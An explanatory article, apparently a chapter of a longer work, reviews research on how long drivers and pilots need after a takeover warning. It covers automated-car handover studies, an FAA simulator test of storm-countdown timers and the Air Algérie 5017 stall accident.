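Researchers who study automated cars have given people warnings of different lengths before the same handover and compared what happened, which the pilot experiments did not do. Most of this research concerns conditionally automated driving, in which a car drives itself on certain roads. The driver may read or watch a film but has to take over when an alert sounds.

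Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such handovers from 2010 to 2025 and concluded that no fixed warning length can suit every driver and situation. The warnings in the experiments they list range from 2 to 60 seconds.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each is a group average, so individual drivers varied even more. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

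Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average, and a longer warning added 1.35 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over than the first, and about half a second faster when they could see the handover coming, for example from the traffic or the weather.

People respond more slowly when they get more notice. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they touch the controls. A driver may therefore take over slowly out of care, or quickly only because they were in trouble.

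In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) removed the time pressure. Their 26 drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper, and resumed control when the car's display prompted them. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway driving, so nobody had been away from the controls for long. The drivers who only monitored the car still took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *We're making driverless cars safer* (2017). Those reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

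*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median delay was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than in urgent handovers. The driver who took 25.7 seconds could presumably have been much quicker in an emergency, but that delay shows how long someone may take to act on a request that doesn't seem urgent. A notice about weather several minutes ahead may not seem urgent to a pilot either.

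### Why the average misleads

Takeover times have a long tail. Most drivers respond within a few seconds of each other, but a few take far longer, and no one can respond before the alert. The slow drivers pull the mean above the median, but the mean is still a poor measure of how slow they are.

One of the experiments in the review, by Körber and colleagues (2016), can serve as an example. Young drivers in medium traffic took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. Suppose that their times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times:

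σ² = ln(1 + (1.44 ÷ 3.32)²) ≈ 0.172, so σ ≈ 0.415

median = 3.32 ÷ e^(0.172 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.05 seconds

95th percentile = 3.05 × e^(1.645 × 0.415) ≈ 6.0 seconds

If the warning had lasted as long as the average takeover time, about 42% of these drivers would not have touched the controls by the time it ended. With a seven-second warning, more than twice that average, just over 2% still would not have, and the rest would only have begun to steer or brake.

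Zhang and colleagues warn that extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, determine how many crashes happen. Experiments tend to miss these cases because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include in the average, so Zhang and colleagues decline to say how long a safe warning would be. Haworth and colleagues proposed designing cockpit alerts for the 95th percentile to address the same problem.

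Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators. Liang and colleagues compare the results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars that Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of those times were shorter than in the simulators, probably because the drivers were test drivers who were watching the road.

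### Five seconds against seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared a five-second warning with a seven-second one. The participants were BMW employees in a moving-base simulator, which simulated a car driving itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over.

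The driver could brake or move into the empty middle lane. Another group drove the same route by hand and came upon the same accident without a warning tone. Gold and colleagues analysed data from 28 drivers in the automated car and 13 who drove by hand.

| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 seconds | 3.10 seconds |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 seconds | 3.65 seconds |
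| Time left after whichever came first | 2.9 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Peak acceleration, automated car | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds' warning acted about 0.8 seconds later than those given five, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. More of them steered around the accident instead of braking, and more checked their mirrors. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups only a minority looked over their shoulder, so a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision with either warning.

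The experiment weakly supports a benefit from two more seconds of warning. The groups were small, and the difference in peak acceleration between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.419). Both groups differed much more clearly from the people driving by hand, who manoeuvred far more gently even with five seconds than the others did with seven. Knowing the traffic beforehand seems to have helped more than the extra two seconds.

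### What drivers do with a longer warning

The review includes other experiments that varied the warning time, by Clark and Feng (2017), Dogan and colleagues (2021), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023), and Wu and colleagues (2024). Each row below shows the effect of a longer warning within one experiment. The rows are hard to compare with each other because the experiments differed in their drivers, speeds and hazards.

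| Experiment | Warnings tested (seconds) | Average takeover times (seconds) | Warning recommended (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 8 or more |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

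Drivers make their first input two or three seconds after the warning begins, almost regardless of its length. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the longest warning was five times the shortest, but takeover time rose by only about half. A longer warning mostly gives drivers more time after they have taken hold of the controls to look around, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out gently.

Liang and colleagues call this additional time the "takeover buffer". For each of ten experiments, they subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended warning, and got an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The sum, a little under nine seconds, is the closest the review comes to a general figure. It may well be too low, because in eight of the ten experiments the researchers recommended the longest warning they had tested, or the only one, and so could not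 tell whether a longer one would have been better.

### Rebuilding a picture of the road

A driver can grab the wheel within a second or two without knowing where the other cars are. To measure how long it takes to learn this, Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, showed 34 people video clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a screen from memory. Their estimates of the number of cars improved with longer clips and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds, roughly three to four times the average takeover time.

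Lu then showed clips to 32 people and also asked them to choose a manoeuvre. In some clips the car ahead slowed to a stop. With nine seconds to watch, people chose correctly in only 75% of these dangerous scenes. With one second, they focused so much on the stopping car that they failed to check the rear-view mirror. Drivers who also have to put down a phone and start steering would presumably do worse than these people, who only had to watch a screen.

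Drivers may take longer to understand the situation when they have to plan ahead. Tan and Zhang, at Pennsylvania State University, gave 31 people warnings of twelve different lengths, from 6 to 60 seconds, before they had to leave a motorway. Situation awareness was better with warnings of 16 seconds or more. The experiment ran online, so it is better evidence of what people noticed than of how well they would have driven.

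Researchers often use eye movements to judge whether a driver is aware of the road again, but this can overestimate the driver's awareness. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, point out that people can look straight at something without noticing it. Some collisions at junctions happen because a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle, fails to register it, and pulls out.

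Steering takes even longer to settle. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before they held their lane steadily. That is more than ten times the average takeover time. But a warning doesn't have to cover the whole period, because a driver can avoid an obstacle long before steering settles.

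### When a warning is too long

Liang and colleagues propose that cars should adapt the warning to the driver and the situation:

warning time = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car's computer would predict the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and what the driver is doing. It would then add a buffer to cover prediction errors and leave time for the manoeuvre. For a given takeover time, the researchers expect the overall outcome to follow an inverted U as the warning gets longer. When the warning is shorter than the takeover time, drivers overreact or crash. As it grows past the takeover time, drivers gain time to understand the road and the outcome improves, until it peaks and then slowly gets worse.

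Experiments like Gold's give good support to the rising side of the curve. The falling side is less certain and has more to do with comfort and efficiency than with crashes. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high with very long warnings but to stop improving, because drivers can't use the extra time. The handover also takes longer, which annoys people. A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and a driver who always gets long warnings may become complacent.

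Liang and colleagues drew the curve from the pattern of earlier findings, but no one has measured it. They call for experiments with warnings that range from far too short to far too long. Existing findings differ on where the peak would be. Wan and Wu (2018) tested warnings of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 sufficient, while the older people in Yin and Pan's (2020) study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

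A warning that is too short leaves the driver without enough time to act, whereas a very long one does harm mainly if it makes the driver take over too early or stop trusting the alerts. A car can avoid some of this harm by warning the driver early but continuing to drive until the driver is needed.

### An early notice and a later request

Several teams have split the alert in two. Van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) had drivers in a simulator do tasks on their phones while the car drove itself. Some heard an early alert, either a repeated burst of sound or an increasing pulse, before the usual request to take over at once. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) summarises research by van der Heiden's team in which the early sound came 20 seconds before the request. Drivers who heard it braked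 sooner after the request, and their heart rates rose less.

An early notice can also explain why the driver must take over. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, studied handovers with advance notice and a stated reason. Gundappa and colleagues report that people generally preferred to get the explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the request 15 seconds before it, rather than both together. This is only a preference, but an experiment by Walch and colleagues (2015) suggests a practical reason to separate the two. Drivers were slower to grab the wheel when an explanation accompanied the request, presumably because it is hard to listen and act at the same time.

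Lu tested the split alert with 41 drivers in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a pedestrian crossing, the car issued a "monitoring request" to watch the road. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would have hit them. On other drives, drivers got only the takeover request. With both alerts, drivers looked at the road in time and handled the takeover better. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the car, although some monitoring requests were not followed by a takeover request.

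In this comparison, drivers who got the monitoring request had 12 seconds' notice in all and the others had five, so the extra seven seconds might explain the whole improvement. To show that two alerts are better than one long alert, researchers would need a third condition with a single request 12 seconds ahead.

### Telling a drone operator what is wrong

Gundappa and colleagues kept the length of the warning the same and varied what it contained. They recruited 400 people online and did not expect them to have flown a drone before. Each person watched ten videos from a drone that flew itself until it ran into a problem such as strong wind or a failing battery. A beep then started a ten-second alert, after which the person had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions, such as going up, going left or landing.

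People chose a correct action in 49% of cases with only beeps, 51% when the display also highlighted the relevant readings, such as wind speed, and 57% when a voice named the problem as well. After looking at the results, the researchers set aside seven scenarios in which people had understood the message but chosen wrongly, or in which the landing options were confusing. In the other 13 scenarios, 68% of choices were correct with the voice and 57% with highlighting alone. The gain from speech is statistically reliable only in those 13 scenarios, so it is probably real but smaller than it appears there.

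Spoken reasons did not help people decide faster. They took about three seconds to choose in all three conditions and ran out of time in only about 3% of cases. Shortening the message from "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude" to a few words made it about a second shorter but did not speed up decisions, and accuracy fell slightly, though perhaps by chance. A few more seconds would probably not have prevented many wrong answers, because people used less than half of the time they had.

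In five of the scenarios the researchers set aside, the drone had a broken propeller or camera and an obstacle ahead. Hearing about the damage led many people to make a plausible mistake: they chose to land, although an icon on the display showed that landing there was impossible. Several participants said afterwards that they would have liked a hint about what to do. The crew of Air France 447 also knew what had failed but not what to do.

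Experienced drivers also want to know why they are being asked to take over. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that appeared to drive itself in real traffic jams. Recurring themes as the assessors thought aloud included the need to assess the surroundings immediately and to understand the reason for the request.

### What carries over to pilots

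Pilots on Air France 447 and in the stall experiment took roughly two to four seconds to make their first input, and average times for groups of drivers mostly fall in the same range.

Pilots have much more training than the drivers in these studies, most of whom had only a short practice drive. If a single earlier takeover makes a driver a second faster, years of simulator sessions should help a pilot more, at least with familiar failures. The slowest pilots may therefore take over faster than the slowest drivers did. But the driving results are still relevant, because trained pilots also differed widely when an emergency surprised them.

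A second pilot should also make very slow takeovers rarer. If one pilot in 20 were too slow for a certain warning, and the two pilots' delays were independent, both would be too slow only once in 400 times (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). But the same alarm startles both pilots and the same false reading can mislead both, so the true figure must be higher. Two pilots also have to spend time telling each other what they know, and the captain of Air France 447 got hardly any update. Neville Stanton told the University of Southampton that a driver who has been away from the controls for an hour needs more of an update than one who has been away for a few minutes, and that his team was borrowing handover methods from aviation to provide it.

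Altitude usually gives a pilot more time than a driver has, but a pilot approaching a storm can't stop to think. A driver who is short of time can brake, as many of Gold's participants did, and a stationary car is usually fairly safe.

The six-second buffer doesn't apply to pilots either, because it reflects the manoeuvres drivers make. Changing lanes moves a car about 3.5 metres sideways. A pilot who wants the FAA's 20 miles of clearance from a storm has to move roughly 10,000 times as far, which took about five minutes in the earlier example even with an immediate turn. A pilot therefore needs most of the warning time to fly the detour and only a small part to prepare for it.

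The longest warning in any of these driving experiments was 60 seconds. The results suggest that a person who has been out of the loop can use perhaps 10 to 40 seconds to look around and settle at the controls, but they don't show what anyone would do with the remaining four minutes of a five-minute warning. The falling side of the inverted U is a poor guide to those four minutes, because delay and mild annoyance matter little to a crew that may be about to enter a storm cell.

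False alarms could matter much more to pilots than to drivers. A storm can weaken or drift away in five minutes, so some early warnings will prove unnecessary. Lu's drivers tolerated unnecessary monitoring requests, but those took only a few seconds of attention, whereas an airline crew might detour many miles.

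## An FAA test of longer storm warnings

In 2020, Ahlstrom and Racine, who worked for contractors at an FAA research centre in New Jersey, published a simulator study of storm warnings that lasted several minutes, much longer than any in the driving experiments. A countdown appeared on the pilot's weather display before the aircraft came within 20 miles of a storm, the recommended minimum distance. Half the pilots got the countdown about six minutes earlier than the rest, but this had no clear effect on how close they flew to the storm.

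### A countdown on the weather display

The idea came from an experiment with a reminder based on distance. Ahlstrom, Racine and colleagues (2019), in *General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment and Decision-Making During Flights*, gave half of their 95 private pilots a weather display. When the aircraft was 20 miles from a storm, the display drew a blue line between them. Of all the pilots, 91% agreed with the advice to stay 20 miles away, but all except two flew closer than that, many without realising it. Asked afterwards whether they had been within 20 miles, 63% of the pilots with the display answered correctly, compared with 33% of those without it.

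Ahlstrom and Racine therefore suspected that pilots misjudge distance. Pilots already use time to plan their fuel and arrival, so a clock might be easier to act on and might also create some urgency. Another weakness of the blue line was that it appeared only when the aircraft had reached the limit.

The 50 pilots in the new study had between 80 and 25,000 flying hours. Ahlstrom and Racine call them private pilots, although 17 reported holding a commercial certificate. Each flew a simulated Cessna 172, a single-engined light aircraft, from near Juneau in Alaska towards Skagway. The route followed a narrowing fjord between steep mountains, and the pilots had to navigate by sight while visibility fell from 15 miles to one. A stationary thunderstorm lay west of the route. The researchers told the pilots about the 20-mile advice beforehand.

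The timer was a small white box beside the aircraft's symbol. It showed how long the aircraft would take to come within 20 miles of the storm on its current course, and two short blue lines showed where the nearest part of the storm was. The box turned yellow when the timer reached zero and stayed yellow until the aircraft left the 20-mile zone. The timer appeared 10 miles before the zone for 24 pilots and 20 miles before it for the other 26.

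Ahlstrom and Racine don't give the aircraft's speed. At 120 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a Cessna 172, the aircraft would cover the two warning distances, 10 and 20 miles, in 5 and 10 minutes. But the clock started at about 2 minutes 50 seconds for the short warning and 8 minutes 50 seconds for the long one. To cover 10 miles in 2 minutes 50 seconds, the aircraft would have to fly at 212 miles an hour, which a Cessna 172 can't do. Either the short warning appeared late or the clock was wrong, so the group with the short warning probably had between 3 and 5 minutes.

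Even three minutes was ample for turning back. At 120 miles an hour (53.6 metres per second) and a bank angle of 25 degrees, the radius of the turn is:

53.6² ÷ (9.81 × 0.466) ≈ 630 metres.

Flying half a circle of that size takes about 37 seconds, so a pilot could wait more than two minutes before turning round and still stay outside the 20 miles.

### How close the pilots flew

The simulator recorded the distance to the nearest hazardous rain every five seconds, and the researchers compared each pilot's closest approach. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a model to estimate how probable each value is. Each 95% interval covers the most probable values and has a 95% chance of containing the true one. The researchers call a difference between groups "credible" only if its interval excludes zero.

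| Result | Short warning | Long warning |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable average for the closest approach | 12.0 miles | 14.6 miles |
| Spread between pilots (standard deviation) | 4.7 miles | 5.4 miles |
| Knew whether they had been within 20 miles | 50% | 64% |
| Calls to automated weather stations | 112 | 93 |

None of these differences is credible. The intervals for the two average distances together span 9.93 to 17.2 miles, so both groups on average went well inside the recommended distance. These intervals describe the averages, and individual pilots varied more widely.

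Ahlstrom and Racine conclude that the two warnings were equally ineffective, but their data don't quite support this. The most probable difference was 2.64 miles in favour of the longer warning, with an interval from −0.74 to 5.86 miles. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is the width of the interval divided by 3.92:

6.60 ÷ 3.92 ≈ 1.68 miles.

The middle of the interval, 2.56 miles, is about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the probability that the longer warning helped at least a little is about 94%. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that six more minutes of warning may have kept these pilots two or three miles farther from the storm. That was not enough to keep most of them 20 miles away.

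The terrain kept pilots who continued north from moving far enough east to stay 20 miles from the storm, so they could follow the advice only by turning back or landing somewhere else. Their closest approach to the storm therefore depended heavily on whether they were willing to give up the trip, which makes it a poor measure of how well pilots steer around a storm.

### What the pilots decided, and when

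The table gives the number of pilots who made each decision and the average time into the flight at which they made it.

| Decision | Short warning | Long warning |
|---|---|---|
| Turn around | 6 pilots, 19 minutes | 8 pilots, 16 minutes |
| Divert to Hoonah | 2 pilots, 13 minutes | 4 pilots, 11 minutes |
| Divert to Juneau | 5 pilots, 13 minutes | 7 pilots, 14 minutes |
| Divert to Gustavus | 1 pilot, 10 minutes | None |
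| Divert to Haines | 8 pilots, 36 minutes | 6 pilots, 24 minutes |
| Continue to Skagway | 2 pilots, 41 minutes | 1 pilot, 59 minutes |

Ahlstrom and Racine compared the times separately for each decision and found no credible differences, which is unsurprising with so few pilots in each comparison. Across all decisions, the pilots took an average of 24.4 minutes to decide with the short warning and 18.2 minutes with the long one. The gap of about six minutes matches the extra warning time. But the times varied so much that a gap this large would arise about one time in ten even if the warning made no difference.

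Haines and Skagway are both at the northern end of the route, so the pilots who chose them had to pass the storm. Ten of the 24 pilots with the short warning chose one of them, compared with seven of the 26 with the long warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The falling visibility probably influenced many of the later decisions more than the storm did.

Even with the timer, pilots didn't have a clear idea of how close they had been. When the researchers asked them to choose their closest distance from four ranges, 15 of the 50 chose correctly, hardly more than the 12 or 13 expected from guessing. Yet the display had shown a yellow box reading zero the whole time they were inside the zone.

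Ahlstrom and Racine suggest that pilots may avoid weather by judging only how far away a storm is, without considering time at all, or that they may have found the symbols hard to understand. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Neither accounts for pilots who understood the advice and the display but preferred to reach their destination. There may have been several such pilots, since they were flying in a fjord with no way round the storm.

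### The clock compared with the blue line

Ahlstrom and Racine also compared their results with the earlier experiment and concluded that pilots avoided the storm less well with the clock than with the blue line. Pilots with the blue line came within 17.4 miles of the storm on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 miles. Pilots with the clock came closer, and their distances varied much more.

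But this comparison leaves out the pilots in the earlier experiment who had no weather display. They stayed 17.9 miles away on average, slightly farther than those with the blue line, and their distances varied just as little (standard deviation 0.87 miles). So the line can't have caused the consistency, and something else about the earlier flights probably kept everyone at about the same distance.

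One likely cause is the simulator. All the pilots in the earlier experiment used a Redbird simulator, while those in the later study used either a Redbird or a Microjet, which had a larger outside view. In the later study, Redbird pilots stayed an average of 15.3 miles from the storm and Microjet pilots 11.2 miles. This difference is credible and larger than the difference between the two warnings. The researchers had wondered whether the size of the outside view would change how far away the storm seemed.

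The later study also had no group without a timer, so it can't show whether a countdown is better than no warning. It shows only that a longer countdown wasn't clearly better than a shorter one.

### What weather displays change

Other experiments have found that better weather information often makes pilots more aware of the weather but has less effect on where they fly. In *Initial Assessment of Portable Weather Presentations for General Aviation Pilots*, Ahlstrom, Caddigan and colleagues (2015) gave some pilots a weather app on a tablet strapped to the leg. These pilots made larger detours than the others but still flew much too close to hazardous rain, coming within 9.65 nautical miles of it on average, compared with 6.93 for pilots without the app.

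*The Effect of Weather State-Change Notifications on General Aviation Pilots' Behavior* (Ahlstrom, Caddigan and colleagues, 2015) reports a second experiment from the same year. Every pilot had a weather display, and half also wore a bracelet that vibrated when certain symbols on the display changed. Two of the vibrations, 14 and 24 minutes into the flight, signalled worsening weather at airports. Pilots with the bracelet opened the first airport's report 60 times, compared with 36 times for the others. They also passed on more weather information to a second aircraft.

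However, pilots with the bracelet flew just as close to the storms, coming within 4.89 nautical miles on average, compared with 5.29 for those without it. They also didn't decide to divert any sooner. Those who diverted made the decision after about 32 minutes, compared with 28.5 minutes in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The bracelet signaled that something had changed but not what or where, so pilots still had to search the display.

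The blue-line experiment had a more encouraging result for poor visibility. The display also warned of areas where forecasters expected low visibility. Of the 46 pilots who had the display, 8 flew into the area with one mile of visibility, compared with 15 of the 49 pilots without it. A display can therefore change pilots' decisions, at least when they have somewhere else to land. This comparison tested the whole display, so the line itself may have contributed little.

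Some pilots use the extra information to take more risk. Hughes (2018), an FAA writer, explains that displays of ground radar data are meant for planning a wide detour around storms that may be 100 miles or more ahead, but some pilots use them to look for gaps between the cells and try to fly through.

This is especially dangerous because, according to Ahlstrom and Racine, images from the American ground radar network can be 15 to 20 minutes out of date when they reach the cockpit. A storm moving at 30 miles an hour travels 7.5 miles in 15 minutes, which is almost four minutes' flying at 120 miles an hour. If the storm were coming towards the aircraft, a timer based on that image could still show 2 minutes 50 seconds when the aircraft was already inside the 20 miles. The simulated storm didn't move, so this problem never arose in the experiment.

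The US National Center for Atmospheric Research has worked on correcting for the delay by estimating the storm's current position to within about 1.5 miles. Ahlstrom and Racine showed the idea to their 50 pilots after the flight. Most thought it worth pursuing, but they worried that some pilots would use the more accurate picture to fly even closer to storms.

Training might help pilots use these displays, but the evidence is mixed. Blickensderfer, Guinn and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of Aviation Weather Information Displays for General Aviation*, found that private pilots misread most kinds of weather report and forecast. According to Flying's *Embry-Riddle Research Shows Many Pilots Struggle to Understand Weather*, a candidate could fail the weather part of the FAA's written exam and still pass the exam. Ahlstrom and Racine's pilots had a median score of only 55% on a weather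 test, but those who scored higher didn't stay farther from the storm. Pilots qualified to fly in cloud didn't stay farther away either. They came within 12.8 miles of the storm on average, compared with 13.8 for the others.

Ahlstrom and Racine recommend more research on training and on alerts that don't require the pilot to look at a screen. They favour the "Digital Copilot", a proposed assistant that could read weather hazards aloud on request. The FAA programme behind their study still funds work on pilots' weather decisions, according to *Ongoing Research Activities Supporting General Aviation Pilots and Weather Information Dynamics* (2025). But no later experiment appears to have compared storm warnings of different lengths.

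### From a light aircraft to an airliner

The pilots in this study were deciding whether to avoid a storm. No autopilot disconnected, no alarm startled them, and none had to work out why the aircraft was behaving strangely. Both groups also had minutes to act, so the study can't show what would have happened with five seconds' warning. Their situation resembles only the early part of a five-minute warning, when an airline crew still has time to choose a route around the storm.

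An airline crew would probably use that time better, because it has a second pilot and an onboard radar that scans the storm directly, so it doesn't have to rely on an old image from the ground. Still, airline crews sometimes fly on towards a storm they have seen, and the private pilots flew closer than 20 miles even though they knew the advice not to.

A crew in a faster aircraft would also need the alert at a greater distance. At 480 knots, an airliner's crew would need it 80 nautical miles before the 20-mile zone to get ten minutes' warning.

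The timer showed pilots how long they had and where the storm was, but it didn't suggest a course. In the fjord, it could have displayed a message that they would have to turn back or land elsewhere to stay 20 miles from the storm, perhaps with the name of the nearest suitable airport. Ahlstrom and Racine didn't test such a message, so we can't tell from their results whether the pilots needed more time or clearer advice.

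## Two storm encounters that lasted minutes

Two airline crews, like the private pilots in the FAA study, had minutes to avoid a storm, but they also had to deal with an autopilot failure. In July 2014, Air Algérie Flight 5017 slowly lost speed near a storm over Mali while its autopilot stayed on. The plane then stalled and crashed, killing all 116 people on board. In May 2025, the crew of IndiGo Flight 6E-2142 saw a storm ahead in northern India, could not get permission to fly around it, and went through it. Their autopilot disconnected inside the cloud, but they landed safely.

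### How ice slowed Air Algérie 5017

The aircraft was an MD-83, a twin-engined jet that the Spanish airline Swiftair flew for Air Algérie. A Malian commission investigated the accident with the BEA's help, and SKYbrary's *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014* summarises the commission's final report of April 2016. The captain had almost 13,000 flying hours and the first officer about 7,000, most of them on this type.

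They took off from Ouagadougou for Algiers at 01:15. During the climb they turned left by a total of 40 degrees to avoid a storm, and later turned back to nearly their original heading. At 01:37 they levelled off at 31,000 feet, where the autopilot held the altitude and the autothrottle held the speed. They had avoided the most active cloud, whose tops were well above 40,000 feet, but probably still flew through ice crystals. Swiftair's operations manual gave no minimum distance for flying around storms.

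The MD-83's autothrottle controls thrust by the engine pressure ratio, which is the pressure of the gas leaving the engine divided by the pressure of the air entering it. It keeps this ratio below a set limit. If ice blocks the sensor that measures the incoming air, the measured pressure is too low and the ratio comes out too high. Suppose the true ratio is 1.70 and the sensor reads 11% low:

1.70 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.91.

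The limit on this flight was about 1.92, so an engine with that error would seem to be almost at its limit while producing much less thrust.

The BEA's *Point d'information sur l'enquête de l'accident survenu dans la région de Gossi*, an interim update on the investigation, reports that the reading for the right engine stopped matching that engine's other data about two minutes after the aircraft levelled off. The same happened with the left engine about 55 seconds later. The autothrottle then held both engines below the thrust needed for level flight.

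The crew probably never switched on the engines' anti-icing system. The investigators could not tell whether the pilots forgot it or decided they didn't need it. The manual called for it when the air temperature measured in flight was below 6°C and the pilots could see moisture, or when ice built up on the windscreen wipers. The investigators thought the flight had met these conditions. However, two large airlines told them that some crews left the system off in cloud if they saw no ice. These sensors can freeze even without visible moisture, and at night the crew had even less chance of seeing the danger.

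### The autopilot held the altitude while the speed fell

The speed began to fall almost exactly six minutes before the autopilot disconnected. Most of the times below come from Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database. The times for the stick shaker and the stall are calculated from the intervals in SKYbrary's summary.

| Time | Event | Before the disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| 01:39:36 | Speed starts to fall from Mach 0.775 | 5 min 59 s |
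| About 01:40:36 | Autothrottle reaches its thrust limit at Mach 0.752 | 5 min |
| 01:41:38 | Difficulties with radio contact begin | 3 min 57 s |
| About 01:44 | Engine readings start to fluctuate | 1 min 35 s |
| 01:44:29 | Crew's last radio message | 1 min 6 s |
| 01:45:06 | Aircraft starts to descend at 203 knots | 29 s |
| 01:45:10 | Stick shaker goes off at 200 knots | 25 s |
| 01:45:13 | Aircraft stalls and the stall warning sounds | 22 s |
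| 01:45:35 | Autopilot disconnects at 162 knots | 0 |

According to the BEA, the speed fell from about 290 knots to 200 in 5 minutes and 35 seconds, an average of 16 knots a minute. Pilots are unlikely to feel such a gradual loss. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so to stay at 31,000 feet the aircraft had to make up for the lost speed by increasing its lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing produces at a given speed. The coefficient had to rise by a factor of:

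(290 ÷ 200)² ≈ 2.1.

The autopilot did this by gradually raising the nose, which increased the angle of attack. The altimeter still showed 31,000 feet as the wing approached a stall.

The energy formula used earlier for Air France 447 shows how much this hid. At the outside temperature of −32°C, Mach 0.775 is about 241 metres per second and Mach 0.561, the speed at which the aircraft began to descend, is about 175. The lost speed was worth a height of:

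(241² − 175²) ÷ (2 × 9.81) ≈ 1,400 metres, or about 4,600 feet.

If the autopilot had held the speed instead of the altitude, the aircraft would have descended by roughly this much, at more than 800 feet a minute, ignoring changes in drag. The pilots would probably have noticed the descent within a minute or two. Because the autopilot was working normally and held the altitude, more than five minutes could pass without any change in altitude for them to notice.

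They did have other cues. The nose was rising, the horizontal stabiliser on the tail was moving unusually, and the airspeed was falling. By the time the speed had fallen to 210 knots, the pointer on the airspeed indicator was close to vertical, and the investigators thought a glance could have shown that the speed was too low.

The earliest clue was a change in the autothrottle's mode about four and a half minutes before the stick shaker went off. The new mode meant the engines were at their limit and still could not reach the selected speed. But the autothrottle had also been in this mode for about 30 seconds at 01:38, while the aircraft was accelerating normally, so the mode alone did not mean trouble. A pilot had to notice that the speed was falling even though thrust was at its limit.

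For just over half of the time the speed was falling, the crew was occupied with the radio. They and the controllers in Niamey tried and failed to reach each other until another aircraft's crew offered to relay messages. In their last message, the pilots reported that they were at 31,000 feet and avoiding weather. The aircraft began to descend 37 seconds later.

The investigators thought the radio trouble and the storm might explain the late reaction. They could not check this because the voice recorder had not been erasing old sound properly and its tape was unusable.

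### Three seconds between the stick shaker and the stall

The speed of 203 knots was low enough to trigger a "SPD LOW" message, but the investigators could say only that the message might have appeared. The airframe probably began to shake at the same moment as the airflow over the wings became unsteady. The stick shaker activated about four seconds later.

The crew had 25 seconds between the stick shaker and the disconnection. But to prevent the stall, they had to take control before it began, so they had only three seconds of useful warning, or seven if they recognised the shaking. Surprised pilots in Landman's stall experiment took an average of 4.1 seconds just to make their first input.

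Stall warnings normally have to come at a speed at least 7% above the stall. The investigators found no certification document that explained why the MD-80 family, to which the MD-83 belongs, had a smaller margin. Between the first shaking and the stick shaker, the aircraft was losing about 0.75 knots per second. At that rate it would have stalled at about 198 knots, only 1% below the speed at which the stick shaker went off. With the normal margin, the stick shaker would have gone off at:

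198 × 1.07 ≈ 212 knots.

The aircraft would then have had 14 knots left to lose instead of two. Losing 14 knots would have taken about 19 seconds at 0.75 knots per second, or about 50 seconds at the slower average rate for the whole period. Either would have given an alert pilot time to lower the nose, although this crew did not react to the stick shaker.

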